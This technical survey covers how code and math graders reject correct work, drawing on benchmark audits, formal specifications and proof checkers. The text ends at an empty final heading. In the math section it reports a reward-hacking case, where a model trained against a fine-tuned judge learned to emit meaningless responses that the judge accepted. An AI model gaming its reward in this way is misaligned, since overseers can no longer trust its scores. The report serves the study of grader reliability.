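Language models often write tests that are too strict. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, had models write test suites for HumanEval and MBPP tasks in one attempt, without reasoning first. The suites rejected 58–92% of correct programs, often because the model had invented a requirement. Discarding every suite that rejected a known correct program cut this to 5% or less, but left only 5–39% of the suites. The models had mostly chosen good inputs but got the expected outputs wrong. When the researchers replaced the wrong outputs with those of a reference solution, they could keep 3 to 11 times as many suites, which still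 caught 94% of wrong programs.

Tools that strengthen existing suites have the same problem. *SWE-ABS* reports a false negative rate of 10.6% because the new tests for 53 tasks depended on the gold patch. Wu and colleagues point out that this is the percentage of tasks affected, not the percentage of correct patches rejected. A faulty test might reject nearly every correct patch for its task or almost none. They recommend judging a strengthened suite by both the wrong patches it catches and the acceptable ones it keeps.

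### Why correct programs fail

The examples in the table come from three audits. Zhang reviewed rejections by MBPP+. A different team, Zhang, Xu and colleagues, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers SWE-bench Verified.

| Cause | Task | What the tests require |
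|---|---|---|
| Wrong expected output | Find the longest run of capital letters (MBPP+) | 0 for `Aaa`, although the right answer is 1 |
| Illegal input | Compute a sum of squares from an integer (MBPP+) | An answer for the decimal number 1000000.0 |
| Unstated convention | Remove names that start with a lowercase letter (MBPP+) | Also removing names with a later capital, such as `McCoy` |
| Undefined boundary case | Decide whether an expression's brackets balance (MBPP+) | One particular verdict on an empty string |
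| Exact string | Warn users that a kind of input is deprecated (SWE-Gym) | The developers' own wording of the warning |
| Private interface | Show Python type hints in diagrams (SWE-bench Verified) | A function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never names |
| Behaviour outside the task | Return a missing root of an equation (SWE-bench Verified) | Fixes for two other issues as well |
| Time limit | MBPP task 781 (MBPP+) | Finishing very large inputs in time, which correct but slow programs do not |

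The wrong output in the first row comes from a bug in the reference solution. The solution overwrites the longest run found so far with the latest one, even if the latest is shorter. As a result, 48 of the task's 102 extra tests expect a wrong answer.

MBPP's task descriptions leave out the name of the function that the tests call. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) gave a Qwen model 128 attempts at each task. The model solved 12% of the tasks at least once with the original descriptions and 79% when the function name was added.

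### SWE-Gym-Verified

SWE-Gym contains 2,438 tasks built the same way as SWE-bench. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues released an audited version called SWE-Gym-Verified. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, each family with its own coding agent.

The audit examines each assertion in the tests that a fix must turn from failing to passing. Both models compare the assertion with the issue and flag it if it might reject a correct patch. For each flagged assertion, each model writes an alternative fix that follows the issue but differs from the gold patch in the flagged detail, and runs the tests on it. The audit counts an error only if the assertion rejects an alternative fix and the model that wrote the fix considers it a reasonable reading of the issue. If the models disagree or are unsure, they review each other's fixes and debate. This longer process cleared 171 of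 the 374 tasks that went through it.

Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55%) had at least one such error. Both models confirmed the verdict for 963 of them, and only one model did for the other 128. About half the errors involved behaviour the issue does not require. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth of them.

The errors were most common in tasks that looked hard. The researchers drew a training sample of 512 tasks and had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, try each one eight times.

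| Result of eight attempts | Tasks | Tests reject correct fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 77 | 57 | 74% |
| Sometimes solved | 435 | 85 | 20% |

These counts leave out tasks that the researchers could repair by adding to the issue. With those included, the shares are 83% and 28%. The models that judged the assertions had no data on how often each task had been solved, so its difficulty by that measure could not have influenced their judgments.

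One task that was never solved comes from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. The issue is a request for one function to return its results in pages, but the tests also check for this in a second function, which isn't in the issue. During training, 30 of 40 attempts failed only the second function's test.

Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, without seeing the models' verdicts or using AI. They reviewed 45 flagged assertions and agreed that 33 required something that neither the issue nor the repository settles. These 33 included all 8 assertions from never-solved tasks and 25 of the 37 (68%) from sometimes-solved tasks. The table's 20% for sometimes-solved tasks is therefore probably too high. Scaling it by 68% gives about 13%, which is also the share of sometimes-solved tasks whose errors both models upheld. Among 30 assertions that the models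 had not flagged, one reviewer found three that went beyond the task and the other found one.

The audit also looked for wrong patches that pass. Of 1,854 distinct passing patches, 484 (26.1%) were false positives. In each case both models judged the patch wrong, and a script showed that it broke behaviour the gold patch preserved. Another 37.3% remained undetermined. Of the 15 false positives the two human reviewers checked, one agreed with 10 and the other with 12, so some of the 484 patches may be correct. But the method finds only broken existing behaviour, so it misses incomplete fixes.

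### Training on the audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The table gives the average share of benchmark tasks solved per attempt.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
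| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with tests added against false positives | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than training on original tasks of similar difficulty. Individual runs overlap on each benchmark, but averaged over both, the worst run on audited tasks gained 2.8 points over the untrained model, compared with 2.3 for the best run on original tasks. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired issue, so the gain comes mostly from replacing bad tasks. The experiment used one small model and three runs per set, so we don't know whether the gain would hold for larger models.

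Developers often drop tasks that the model never solves. This removes some bad tests, but it had little effect here because under GRPO, if all eight attempts at a task get a reward of 0, every advantage is zero and the task has almost no influence on the model. Dropping never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the sample's flawed tasks, but those tasks supplied only 4% of the training signal from flawed tasks, measured by the number of groups whose rewards differed.

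Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves do more harm, such as the deprecation warning in the earlier table. In one group of eight attempts at that task, all eight added a warning, as the issue asked. The two that passed reproduced the developers' sentence, while four others failed only because they worded the warning differently. GRPO therefore made the model more likely to reproduce a sentence that the issue does not contain.

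The tests added to catch false positives covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample of patches. They had no detectable effect on the benchmark scores (−0.1 and +1.1 points). But the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches, so we can't tell from these scores whether the model wrote fewer wrong patches.

### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

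| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests enforce specific implementation details | 35.5% |
| Tests check functionality the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

OpenAI audited only tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The share for the whole benchmark is at least that high, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks.

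Some models passed tests that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had put in this category. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A strict test can therefore reward a model for having seen the solution in training.

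OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents examined the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarizes this as about 30%. "Broken" also covers tests that are too weak, so this figure isn't a false negative rate.

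*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) looked only for strict tests and covered every task in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models read each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models predicted that some reasonable correct fix would fail. This flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro. In a check on tasks that had already been labeled, the method flagged 89% of those whose tests human auditors had found too strict and 4% of those known to be fine. These were mostly clear cases, so the method may do worse on borderline ones.

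### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

In October 2026, the data company Scale AI and the AI developer Reflection AI published a repaired version of the benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642 (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026).

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
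| Grading setup or environment decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Instruction gives away test or solution details | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The first two rows total 156 tasks, or 21% of the benchmark. Faults in the grading setup were more common, but correcting them did not necessarily change any verdicts. For example, on Go tasks the grader ran the whole repository's tests when it needed only a few, and sometimes ran out of memory or time. On some Python tasks, it started up to 128 parallel processes on small test files and crashed.

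The work took 23 engineers 404 hours, about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the last round of automated audits had flagged. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 of these tasks. For the rest, they followed the rule that the instruction must state every behaviour the hidden tests check, but not how the gold patch implements it. They did not loosen tests to fit an instruction. After each change to an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch solved the task from the new text. The engineers kept the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

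One repaired task, from the security scanner vuls, involves listing the applications on a Mac. When the scanner could not read an application's name, agents reported the folder name, `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. No agent solved the task in the earlier runs, but all five systems tested solved it after the engineers specified that the `.app` ending must be removed.

### A procedure for finding strict tests

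The audits suggest a sequence of checks that starts with programs that should pass, though even the reference solution may fail. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) excluded one HumanEval task and one MBPP task because their reference solutions failed the hidden tests in its setup.

A builder should then run the test on several independently written correct programs. For the second-largest task, the brute-force program from the earlier section returns `None` on `[4,4]` because its loop ends without finding a value, so a builder who checked the test only against that program would keep it. The equally correct `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` stops with an error on the same input, which reveals the problem. The programs should also come from different sources. When Chen and colleagues ran their surviving suites on correct programs from outside the Qwen family, the rate of false rejections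 rose from 1.0% to 6.4%.

Repository tasks seldom come with several correct solutions to run against the tests, so the builder has to write them. The builder lists what each assertion requires, looks for requirements that neither the task nor the repository specifies, and writes a fix that makes a different choice. The fix should be correct in every other way, because otherwise its failure doesn't show that the tests are too strict. In the SWE-Gym audit, 98% of the alternative fixes passed all the tests of existing behaviour. The audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model use.

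Tasks that no model solves deserve the closest look. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of 30 leading agents had solved, compared with 5% of those that at least 90% of the agents had solved. It also helps to see which tests the attempts fail. On flagged tasks, 90% of failed patches failed only the tests written for the issue, compared with 51% on unflagged tasks. Solve rates don't prove whether a task is fair, because a fair task can be too hard for every model and a model can solve an unfair one, as the `edit_only` case shows.

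### Relaxing the test or completing the statement

A builder who finds an assertion that is too strict can relax it. Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests of 108 flagged tasks, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only those tests. Of these, 61% now passed. One issue asked for a web form to include a maximum length. The original test required the program to store the number 255, while the relaxed test accepted any code that produced the right form.

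Looser tests pass more patches even when the original tests were fair. To measure this, the researchers had the model loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. Most of these newly passing patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% therefore probably includes some wrong patches.

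A relaxed test must still pass on the gold patch and fail on the unfixed code, but these checks don't show that it is strict enough. One issue asked pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to stop storing data in a particular folder and instead follow a standard for where such data belongs. The relaxed test for this issue would accept `/tmp/pylint`, which the standard does not support. A builder should therefore also run the relaxed test on patches known to be wrong.

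The other option is to keep the test and complete the statement. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 588 tasks, and 184 passed a second audit and a check that the addition did not give away the solution. On repaired tasks they remeasured, the small model succeeded in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts, compared with no change on unrepaired tasks. In another moto task, the tests required a particular error message, and adding it to the issue raised the model's successes from none to seven. But added requirements can make a task easier than intended. In one case, the repair had to name the function that the test calls, which also told the agent where to make the fix.

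Adding the missing requirement to the task statement works for a benchmark or training set, because future attempts will see the new text. It can't correct the grades of existing patches, whose writers never saw the requirement. To use the suite as a gold reference for those patches, the builder has to relax the test or leave the task out. If the test depends on a private detail that would give away the solution, leaving the task out is usually the only fair choice.

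### Who decides what is reasonable?

Running an alternative fix shows whether the test rejects it, but not whether the fix is correct. Someone still has to decide whether it is a reasonable reading of the task. Aggarwal and Hu's judges imagine competent developers who know the repository and have read the task, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. The judges then ask whether every correct fix these developers wrote would pass.

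This standard leaves room for disagreement. One SWE-Gym issue, from the medical imaging library MONAI, describes a function that adds an unwanted dimension to arrays that have none. The issue names the cause and illustrates it with a plain integer. The test also includes an integer, so a fix that handles only arrays fails. One model family judged that the issue covers only arrays, while the other judged that a fix must also correct integers to address the cause. Both positions are defensible, and the researchers removed the task.

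Zhang and colleagues do not count a requirement, such as a naming convention, as an error if a developer could infer it from the surrounding code. Aggarwal and Hu's judges can't see the repository, so they may flag requirements that the existing code makes clear.

The rulings can change the result considerably. In the MBPP+ audit, the share of rejections that Zhang counted as real bugs fell from 69% to 48% as the rules for excusing a program grew. It is therefore best to write the rules down before looking at the results, and to have people who wrote neither the tests nor the fix judge the task. The figures should also show the cases that remain disputed. For SWE-Gym, that means reporting that both model families found a strict test in 48% of the judged tasks, and at least one did in 55%.

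## Formal specifications and proofs as references for code

Before a proof can replace tests, someone has to write a formal specification, which states in a formal language what the program must do. Its precondition defines the legal inputs, as an input validator does for tests. Its postcondition defines which outputs are correct for each legal input, so it replaces expected outputs.

For the second-largest task, call the input list `xs` and the output `r`. The precondition P is that the list has at least two distinct values:

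$$P(xs):\quad \exists\, a, b \in xs,\ a \neq b$$

The postcondition Q is that the result is in the list and exactly one distinct value in the list is larger:

$$Q(xs, r):\quad r \in xs \ \text{ and }\ |\{\,y \in xs : y > r\,\}| = 1$$

The braces denote a set, so a repeated value counts once. A program f is correct if its output meets the postcondition on every legal input:

$$\forall xs,\quad P(xs) \Rightarrow Q(xs, f(xs))$$

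The proof for `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` is short. `set(xs)` contains the same values as the list, each once, and the precondition guarantees at least two. After sorting, only one item follows the second-to-last, and it is larger because no two items are equal. This last step fails for `sorted(xs)[-2]` because the final two items can be equal.

### Four ways to get a specification wrong

A proof shows only that the program meets the specification. Suppose the builder writes a weaker postcondition, requiring only that the result is in the list and that some element is larger. For `[1,2,3]`, this accepts 1 as well as the right answer, 2. The program `min(xs)` meets this postcondition on every legal list, so a verifier would certify it. The weak postcondition does reject `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which returns 3 on `[3,3,1]`, so a builder who tried only that wrong program would not notice the problem.

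*VeriContest* calls a specification sound if every correct program satisfies it, and complete if only correct programs do. The weak postcondition is therefore sound but incomplete. Other researchers, including Barr and colleagues in their definitions for test oracles, swap the two terms, so it helps to check which meaning a paper intends.

Preconditions can be wrong too. The table gives one example of each fault and a known case that reveals it.

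| Fault | Example | Consequence | Case that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcondition too weak | Something in the list is larger | `min(xs)` can be proved correct | Accepts the wrong output 1 for `[1,2,3]` |
| Postcondition too strict | Exactly one item is larger, counting repeats | No program can be proved correct | Rejects the right output 1 for `[3,3,1]` |
| Precondition too strict | No value repeats | `sorted(xs)[-2]` can be proved correct | Rejects the legal input `[3,3,1]` |
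| Precondition too weak | The list has at least two items | No program can be proved correct | Accepts the illegal input `[4,4]` |

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used all four kinds of case to test specifications that AI agents had written for 581 Codeforces problems. The cases came from the official tests and from "hacks", inputs that contestants had submitted to break each other's programs. Cases that a specification should reject were essential, because one model's specifications accepted everything they should for 77% of the problems but also rejected everything they should for only 58%.

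A specification can be too loose in one part and too strict in another. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a Java method that swaps the case of letters and returns any other character unchanged. A verifier confirmed that the method met a specification written by a model. But the postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital, so a method that turned `a` into `Q` would satisfy it. The precondition also excludes legal inputs such as `+`.

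### What the tools can decide

| Tool | What it checks | How it finds the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Verus | Programs in Rust, a widely used language | An automatic solver, with hints from the programmer |
| Dafny | Programs in its own language, which has specifications built in | The same |
| Lean | Programs and theorems written in Lean | A person or model writes the proof, and the kernel checks it |
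| Equivalence checker | Two programs, or two versions of one | A solver looks for an input on which they differ |

The most important hint is usually a loop invariant, a condition that holds before a loop starts and after every pass. For program C from the earlier section, the natural invariant is that its two variables hold the two largest distinct values among the items already read. Program C starts both variables at 0, so the invariant is false for a list of negative numbers, and the proof fails at the bug.

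A failed proof doesn't show that the program is wrong. The solver may have run out of time, or the programmer may have left out a hint. A formal reference therefore has three verdicts: proved correct, shown wrong by a counterexample, and unknown. An auditor who counts "unknown" as "wrong" will blame the grader for accepting correct programs.

An equivalence checker compares a program with a reference solution, so it needs no postcondition. If it finds an input on which the two differ, such as `[3,3,1]`, the auditor can run both to confirm the difference. If it proves that no such input exists, the programs agree on every input, which testing on sampled inputs can't establish. Because no algorithm can decide equivalence for programs in general, these tools sometimes return no answer or only check inputs up to a fixed size.

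*Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs* (2025) describes a method that finds database bugs by running pairs of queries that should return the same result. When a language model decided which queries were equivalent, the first 20 bug reports were all false alarms. A prover guards against such mistakes, but it failed to prove 8 of 10 pairs that were equivalent. A model made the same kind of mistake with programs in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025). In the paper's 20 examples, it called 12 pairs of programs equivalent and was wrong about six.

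### VeriContest: proofs for contest problems

*VeriContest* contains 1,006 problems from Codeforces and LeetCode. Each has a specification, a Rust program accepted by the source site, and a proof checked by Verus. Experts wrote 91 of these by hand. An AI agent produced most of the rest, and at least two experts reviewed each one.

The builders then tested the postconditions with wrong outputs, which they got by running faulty versions of the solutions and by altering correct outputs. They translated 85% of the postconditions into ordinary programs that could check these outputs automatically. The tests exposed 60 incomplete postconditions, even though each already had a correct program with a valid proof. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if it is absent. Its specification did not exclude other negative numbers, so it accepted −9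 and −8. Including those with faults found by reviewers, 132 of the 1,006 specifications (13.1%) needed correction.

The specifications also support the verified input generators described earlier, since each program's precondition becomes its generator's postcondition. Some generators have special modes for inputs likely to expose mistakes, such as lists with many duplicates. The verified program supplies the expected outputs, for an average of 246 tests per problem. Generating tests may be the most practical use of a formal reference in an audit, because the tests can grade programs that nobody has proved correct.

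Proving each submission directly is much harder. Given a correct specification and a correct program, GPT-5.5 produced a valid proof in one attempt for only 13.8% of the problems. A reference that counted every failed proof as a wrong program would have had a false negative rate of 86%. With up to ten rounds of repair, GPT-5.5 proved 48.5% of a 200-problem sample, and newer models probably do better.

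### SWE-Proof: specifications for repository tasks

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For each task, AI agents who could see the gold patch wrote a specification and translated the changed code into a language that a verifier could check. They wrote assumptions, called axioms, about the unchanged functions that this code calls, and tested these axioms against the real functions rather than proving them. The fixed code had to pass verification, and the original buggy code had to fail it.

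In one issue, Matplotlib histograms were partly cut off because the program had miscalculated the plot's boundaries. The postcondition requires every point to lie inside a box and each side of the box to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, a program could satisfy the specification by returning an enormous box.

The researchers used these specifications to look for faults in patches by Claude Opus 4.8. In one experiment, the model wrote its own requirements in structured English before writing each patch. Of the 500 patches, 421 passed the benchmark's tests. A language model then searched these for behavior that violated the formal specification, counting only violations that occurred with the model's patch and not with the gold patch. It found violations in 122 of the 421 (29.0%). The paper also reports a lower overall pass rate for this experiment, which would put the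 share at about 32%. A similar audit of patches written without the requirements step rejected about 32% of the passing patches, lowering the success rate from 85.0% to 58.2%.

These percentages are much higher than the 7.6% and 8.5% that Yao and colleagues and PROBE found on the same benchmark, and closer to the 29.6% of patches for which PatchDiff found any difference from the gold patch. They may be higher because the agents saw the gold patch while writing the specifications and turned some of its incidental choices into requirements. At least some specifications require things that the issue does not. For example, one issue in the machine-learning library scikit-learn suggests capping a value at 1, but the formal specification requires infinity because the gold patch sets the value to infinity. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same kind of audit rejected about 72% of the passing patches, compared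 with Yao and colleagues' 29.2%. The 29.0% is therefore better read as the share of patches that violate a detailed specification than as the share that are wrong.

Ma and colleagues state several limits. Nothing can formally guarantee that a specification matches an issue written in ordinary language. The verifier checks a translation of the patch, not the Python code itself, so the result also depends on the translation and the axioms. The researchers checked the translation and axioms using generated inputs and language-model auditors, which provide evidence but not proof. Even if an auditor finds no violation, the patch may still be incorrect.

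### How often do models write wrong specifications?

Most results from 2026 suggest that a builder should test a model's specification before trusting it. The most favourable result comes from *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), in which models wrote Dafny specifications and received feedback when those specifications accepted outputs known to be wrong.

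| Source | Task | Correct specifications |
|---|---|---|
| *VeriContest* | 1,006 contest problems, one attempt | 57% (GPT-5.5) |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 581 contest problems, agents with tools | 78% (Gemini 3.1 Pro); 51–58% (two other leading models) |
| Ma and colleagues | 500 repository tasks | 46–61%, depending on the verifier (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* | 110 Dafny programs, with test feedback | 96% |

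The studies used different tasks and standards, so the table can't be used to rank the models. "Incorrect" also covers different problems. In *VeriContest*, 72% of GPT-5.5's failures were syntax errors, which a verifier catches immediately. Specifications that were well formed but wrong are more dangerous, but they made up only about 12% of all its specifications. In repository tasks, incorrect specifications usually left out part of the required behavior.

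A specification can be so weak that proving a program meets it gives almost no evidence that the program is correct. When asked for a specification, program and proof for the first-and-last-position problem, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct program but proved only that the result has two entries. A program that always returned two zeros would also satisfy this specification.

Models can also copy a program's bug into its specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models a task description and a program without revealing whether it was correct. Some wrong programs passed verification because the specification was too weak or described what the program did instead of what the task required. More elaborate prompting did not eliminate the problem. The safest approach is to write the specification before seeing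 the program being evaluated.

Asking another model to review the specification is not enough. When Agarwal and colleagues had a model judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that failed an executable test.

### Is the specification as hard to write as the program?

If a specification is as hard to write as the program, a formal reference may only move the difficulty and the mistakes into the specification. There is good evidence for this objection. The median specification in *VeriContest* has 26 lines, compared with 33 for the program, and the proof adds another 94. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems but correct specifications for only 57%. Agarwal and colleagues found that a model could write a working program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. Expert-written specifications are also expensive. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025)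 note in *VeriEquivBench* that reliance on them had limited existing datasets to a few hundred simple problems.

But some of the models' difficulty comes from unfamiliar syntax, and a specification has two advantages that count against the objection. First, it describes the result, not how to compute it. A sorting program's output must be in ascending order and contain the same items as the input, however complicated the algorithm is. Second, a builder writes the specification once and can use it to check thousands of programs.

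A specification can also be useful without proofs. The brute-force program for the second-largest task is almost a direct copy of the postcondition. Running a postcondition on a program's outputs also checks them, and it accepts every correct answer even when a problem has several. This check covers only the tested inputs, but it takes far less work than proving each program correct.

### Where proofs pay and where tests remain

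Proofs are most worthwhile for small functions and algorithms with precise requirements, especially if a right answer is easier to recognize than to compute. They also suit compilers because the main requirement, that the compiled program behave like the source program, is already clear. In hardware design, engineers can compare an optimized circuit with a simpler one. A circuit without memory has a fixed number of input bits, so in principle a solver can always decide whether two such circuits are equivalent, though it may take too long.

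Even contest problems, which have unusually precise statements, often don't fit verification tools. *VeriContest* screened 3,654 problems and excluded 2,294, mostly because they needed unsupported language features or complex data structures. Another 354 failed because neither the agent nor the experts could complete a proof in the allowed time of about 40 minutes per problem.

Tests remain the only practical reference for requirements that don't concern the values a program computes. Ma and colleagues could not write a usable specification for 22 of 266 Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Sixteen of these only rename or move code, and the others change how a function is called, how it stores data internally, or its effects outside the program. A test can check that a command has its new name, but a postcondition can't, because the old and new versions both satisfy it. Proofs of postconditions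 also don't cover speed, so a verified program can still exceed a time limit.

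## Using a proof assistant to check math graders

The inexpensive graders for math are matchers, which compare final answers with an answer key, and model judges. A proof assistant can be the gold reference for both. When matchers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct work, while judges are more likely to accept wrong work.

### What matchers and judges get wrong

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used matchers on responses to problems from four math datasets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference, and two people who checked 1,000 examples closely agreed with those verdicts. The matchers' precision was above 99%, but their recall averaged only 86%, meaning they rejected about one correct answer in seven. For example, a correct response was rejected because it gave an angle as 0.5π and the key gave it as 90°. Recall was 78%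 on the hardest dataset. It also fell as the models being graded got stronger, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare. On a set of general science questions, one matcher's recall was only 47%.

A model judge can recover some of these answers. Huang and colleagues had a small judge review only the answers the matcher rejected, which raised recall by about 3 points and kept precision above 98%. Training with both gave an average benchmark score of 57.3, compared with 55.0 for the matcher alone.

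The result got worse after the judge was fine-tuned to be more accurate. On a fixed set of answers, the new judge had higher precision and recall than the old one. But after about 450 training steps, the model had learned to produce meaningless responses that the judge accepted. The model's reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses fell. A judge's error rates on ordinary responses therefore don't show how it will behave as a reward, so an auditor should also sample responses from late in training. A judge that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning did not have this problem.

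Newer measurements of model judges' error rates vary widely. Gupta and Joshi cite one judge with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. Another accepted 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes as each other, as the programs in the voting experiments did. By one estimate, nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training with a matcher to training with model judges, and found that a strong judge helped most on problems whose answers were hard to compare automatically.

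Written proofs are harder to judge than answers. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, compared six models with human graders on olympiad-level proofs. The models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and a prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading made the models reject many correct proofs. Smaller models often accepted flawed proofs, either by repeating the faulty reasoning or by inventing a missing argument themselves.

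*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found a similar trade-off on 21 research-level proofs. Its strict step-by-step checker, which also used language models, caught all 10 invalid proofs but passed only 8 of the 11 valid ones. In both papers, a "false negative" is a flawed proof that the checker accepted, because finding a flaw counts as the positive result.

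### From a problem to a checked proof

To check a final answer with a proof assistant, an auditor translates the problem and the answer into a formal statement, searches for a proof of it, and has the kernel check the proof. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *JURY-RL*. Let x and y be positive real numbers with 3x + 4y < 72. What is the maximum value of xy(72 − 3x − 4y)? A response gives the answer 1152. Slightly rearranged, the Lean statement is:

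```lean
theorem max_value :
  sSup {z : ℝ | ∃ x y : ℝ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 3*x + 4*y < 72 ∧
    x * y * (72 - 3*x - 4*y) = z} = 1152
```

The braces define the set of all values z that the expression can take. The symbol `∃` means "there exist", `∧` means "and", and `ℝ` stands for the real numbers. The function `sSup` gives the set's least upper bound, the smallest number that no value in the set exceeds. The theorem states that this bound is 1152.

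The proof has two parts. First, the expression reaches 1152 when x = 8 and y = 6, because 8 × 6 × (72 − 24 − 24) = 1152. Second, it can't exceed 1152. The three positive numbers 3x, 4y and 72 − 3x − 4y add up to 72, and the product of three positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so their product is at most 24³, or 13,824. This product is 12 times the expression, so the expression is at most 13,824/12 = 1152.

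A language model wrote this argument in Lean, and the kernel accepted it. A much larger model, used as a judge, got the same case wrong. It assumed that x and y were equal at the maximum, which they aren't, and computed the wrong value.

This statement differs slightly from the problem because an expression doesn't always reach its least upper bound, but the proof shows that this one does.

In *JURY-RL*, one model writes up to eight translations, a second picks one that seems to match the problem, and a third makes up to 16 attempts at a proof. An auditor who already trusts the answer key can do less work by proving only that the response's answer equals the key, for example that √8 = 2√2. This is enough to find the matcher's false negatives, but it won't reveal errors in the key.

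### Proved, refuted or unknown

Suppose a second response to the same problem gives 1000. The statement with 1000 in place of 1152 is false, so the prover can't prove it. But as with programs, a failed proof only makes the verdict "unknown". To refute the answer, the prover has to prove the negation, which ends in `≠ 1000` instead of `= 1152`. This is easy once the first proof exists, since a number that equals 1152 can't also equal 1000.

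The checker in *JURY-RL* returns either "verified" or "inconclusive". "Inconclusive" covers both wrong answers and correct answers that the prover could not prove. The checker verified about 30% of correct answers with one proof attempt per statement and nearly 90% with 16 attempts.

An invented example shows how far counting the unknowns as wrong can bias an audit. A grader accepts 600 answers, of which 540 are correct, so its true precision is 90%. The prover tries both the statement and its negation for each answer, with these results:

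| | Proved | Refuted | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 378 | 0 | 162 | 540 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

If the auditor counts the 192 unknowns as wrong, the grader's precision appears to be 378/600, or 63%. Leaving them out gives 378/408, or 93%, which is closer to the true precision but too high, because the prover settled a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. Without checking the unknowns, the auditor knows only that precision is between 63% (if all of them are wrong) and 95% (if all are correct).

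The auditor should therefore report coverage, the share of cases with a definite verdict. Here it is 408/600, or 68%. A precision of 93% at 68% coverage is a much weaker result than the same precision at 99% coverage. People can narrow the range by grading a random sample of the unknowns.

Unknowns are unlikely to be a random sample of the problems. In *JURY-RL*, the translating model wrote a statement that Lean could read, whether or not it matched the problem, for 95.4% of the MATH-500 problems but only 66.7% of the harder AIME 2025 problems. A reference with low coverage may therefore leave out the hardest problems, where a grader's error rate could be quite different.

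Matchers can also fail to give a verdict. *Where the Verifier Fails* compares two matchers. The first judged only 87.3% of its inputs but got all of those right, while the second judged every input but wrongly rejected some correct answers. If a developer counts missing verdicts as errors, the first has an error rate of 12.7% and the second 4.8%. But the first matcher's errors would all be skipped answers, which the developer could send to another grader.

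### Is the mathematics wrong, or only the Lean code?

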